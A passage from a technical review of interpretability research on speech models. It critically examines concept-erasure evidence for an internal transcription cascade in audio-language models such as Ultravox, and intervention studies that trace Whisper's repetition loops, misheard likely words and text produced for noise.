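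Erasing a random subspace is a weak control when the concept lies along the directions in which hidden states vary most, because a random subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions contains on average only $k/d$ of the total variance. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) found LEACE most effective for such concepts. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) adds a fairer control that uses directions estimated from shuffled labels, which also tend to have high variance. It is also useful to check, as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) does, whether the edited model can still do an unrelated task.

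### Do audio-language models transcribe first?

These controls matter for a strong claim about audio-language models. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, proposes that when a transcript contains everything a task needs, such a model behaves like a cascade, in which a recogniser transcribes the speech and a text model answers. To compare like with like, Billa paired Whisper with the same text model that each audio-language model contains. Agreement between two systems is measured by

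$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of examples on which they give the same answer and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Ultravox, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, had a $\kappa$ of 0.93 with its cascade on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on the sentiment of film reviews. When both systems got a topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. For Qwen2-Audio, agreement on the three tasks ranged from 0.54 to 0.85.

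Billa then tested whether the text inside Ultravox is enough to produce its answers. Billa used a logit lens to decode layer 31 into words, then had a separate copy of Llama answer from those words alone. Its agreement with Ultravox was 0.94 on topics, but only 0.25 on common-sense questions and 0.14 on sentiment. A few correct keywords are enough to identify a topic, but the sentiment of a review can reverse if the decoded words leave out a "not".

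The test of necessity used LEACE at nine layers at once. The text eraser removed 159 dimensions that predict the first word of an utterance, and the acoustic eraser removed two that predict loudness and pitch. These are the accuracies for Ultravox:

| Erased | Topic (4 classes) | Sentiment (2 classes) | Common sense (5 options) | Emotion (7 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% |
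| text, 159 dimensions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| random, 159 dimensions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
| loudness and pitch, 2 dimensions | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% |

Text erasure also reduced Qwen2-Audio to 0.0% on every task. Billa concludes that both models need their internal text representations.

But 0% is too low to support that conclusion. A model that had lost only the content of the recording could still guess, and would be right about half the time on sentiment and a quarter of the time on topics. Scores near zero suggest that the edited models no longer gave valid answers at all. The eraser was fitted to audio positions but also acted on text positions while the model generated its answer, so it may have damaged the ability to write. Billa also switched off the centring in LEACE, because the average audio state caused the model to collapse when applied to text.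 Without centring, the edit becomes

$$h - hP = \big[h - (h-\mu)P\big] - \mu P,$$

so every state loses the constant vector $\mu P$ as well, which can take it outside its normal range.

The random control does not remove this doubt. Billa describes its effect as negligible on topics and sentiment, but it lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on common sense and by more than half on emotion. In a model of width 4,096, 159 random dimensions contain on average only 3.9% of the variance. The number of dimensions is also a poor guide to the size of an edit. On sentiment, erasing two acoustic dimensions did ten times as much damage as erasing 159 random ones. A better test would erase text only at the audio positions, report how many answers are valid, and apply the same eraser to Llama with a written transcript. Until such a test is done, the agreement in answers and errors is better evidence for an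 internal cascade in Ultravox than the collapse is.

### Whisper's loops and misheard words

Glazer and colleagues used interventions to trace two kinds of error inside Whisper-large-v3. The first is the repetition loop, in which the decoder writes the same phrase over and over. They collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that cause loops. In each of the decoder's 32 layers, they either set the cross-attention, self-attention and feed-forward outputs to zero or replaced them with activations from a clean recording.

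Editing cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76% of the loops, and editing it in layer 18 resolved a further 13%. These percentages are consistent with 78 and 13 recordings out of 102. Editing self-attention or feed-forward components had no measurable effect, which is good evidence that not every disturbance of the decoder ends a loop. It makes sense that cross-attention matters, since it is the decoder's only source of information about the audio.

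The result for a single head is less clear. Head 13 of layer 18 reportedly suppressed repetition "by 78.1%", but no whole number of recordings out of 102 gives this figure (79 would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%). The percentage may be based on a different set of recordings or on the amount of repeated text. If it is a share of nearly all the recordings, this one head would be at least as effective as all of layer 23, and intervening at either place could stop most loops. Glazer and colleagues describe head 13 as one of 640, but that is only the number of cross-attention heads. Including the self-attention heads in the encoder and decoder, the model has 1,920.

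The search tried two types of edit on 96 blocks, and the paper describes no separate recordings for confirming the best-performing edits. It also gives no word error rates after the edits, so a transcript that no longer loops may still be wrong. The recordings were selected because they cause loops. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) built 1,440 clips that repeat a sound a known number of times. In at least 95% of them, large-v3 wrote no more repetitions than the clip contained, whereas the smaller turbo version sometimes wrote over 18 times as many.

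Comparisons between models support the idea that loops come from the decoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio and classified the words that recognisers inserted. Loops made up 86% of the insertions by Whisper-small but under 2% of those by wav2vec 2.0, which has no text decoder. They made up only 3% of the insertions by a recogniser built on the language model Qwen3, so generating text one token at a time does not necessarily cause loops.

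The second kind of error is a likely word in place of the spoken one, such as "white rice" for "white lice". Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences of this type, and Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153. They then replaced the activations of single components with activations recorded on white noise:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a(x) + \alpha\,a(x_{\text{noise}})$$

This restored the spoken word in 136 of the 153 cases, or 89%. Patches in the encoder restored it in 130. Glazer and colleagues conclude from this that the encoder contributes to the bias towards likely words.

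The 89% appears to count a case as restored if any component worked. Whisper has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks in the encoder and 96 in the decoder, and Glazer and colleagues also patched individual heads. If each of the 160 blocks independently had a 1.4% chance of restoring the word, the total would already be

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{160} \approx 0.9.$$

Real patches are not independent, but the calculation shows how little each one has to do. Patches in the decoder restored 126 cases, so at least 120 could be restored by patching either the encoder or the decoder. One would expect this overlap if "lice" and "rice" had nearly equal scores and many small disturbances could change which one scored higher.

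Glazer and colleagues report no matched control. One could run the same search on the 547 sentences that Whisper did not get wrong in this way and count how often some patch changes its output from the spoken word to the likelier one. If this happened as often as the reverse, the patches would show only that Whisper's choice between the two words is unstable. One could also choose the best component on half of the errors and test it on the other half.

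### Text written for noise

Whisper also tends to transcribe noise as speech. This is a separate failure, and the evidence for where it arises comes from different heads. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ablated self-attention heads in the decoder of large-v3 and ran the model on 8,732 short recordings of city sounds. The unedited model produced text for 99.97% of them.

| Ablated head numbers | Recordings with text | Word error rate, clean speech |
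|---|---|---|
| none | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that 3 of 20 heads account for over 75% of these hallucinations. But each number appears to stand for one head in every decoder layer, which would make 96 heads out of 640, since the fine-tuning that followed covered heads 1, 6 and 11 in all 32 layers. The outputs of a layer's heads are added together, so their order is arbitrary, and head 1 in one layer has no special relation to head 1 in the next. The effects of ablating different heads are also not additive. Ablating head 1 alone lowered the hallucination rate by more than 30 points, while ablating heads 1 and 11 together lowered it slightly less.

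Wang and colleagues also call twelve heads robust because ablating any one of them raised the share of recordings on which Whisper produced text. But Whisper had stayed silent on only about three recordings before any ablation, so the rise can't have involved more than those.

Much of the text is also harmless. The single word "so" made up 55.2% of the outputs, and only 8.5% were longer than five tokens. The measured hallucination rate therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, large-v3 produced text for all 1,168 clips without speech, but only 89.9% counted as hallucinations under a stricter rule, and the gap was wider for some other Whisper versions.

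Fine-tuning the selected heads on noise with empty transcripts worked better than removing them. It produced the 15.5% hallucination rate reported earlier, with almost no loss on clean speech, and cut the number of outputs longer than five tokens from 742 to 91. Fine-tuning the whole decoder for three epochs made it produce empty transcripts for speech too. This supports changing only part of the decoder, but fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen heads might have worked as well. Aparin and colleagues reduced the same kind of error by steering the encoder and leaving the decoder's weights unchanged. A successful edit therefore shows where the error can be prevented, but not necessarily where it begins.
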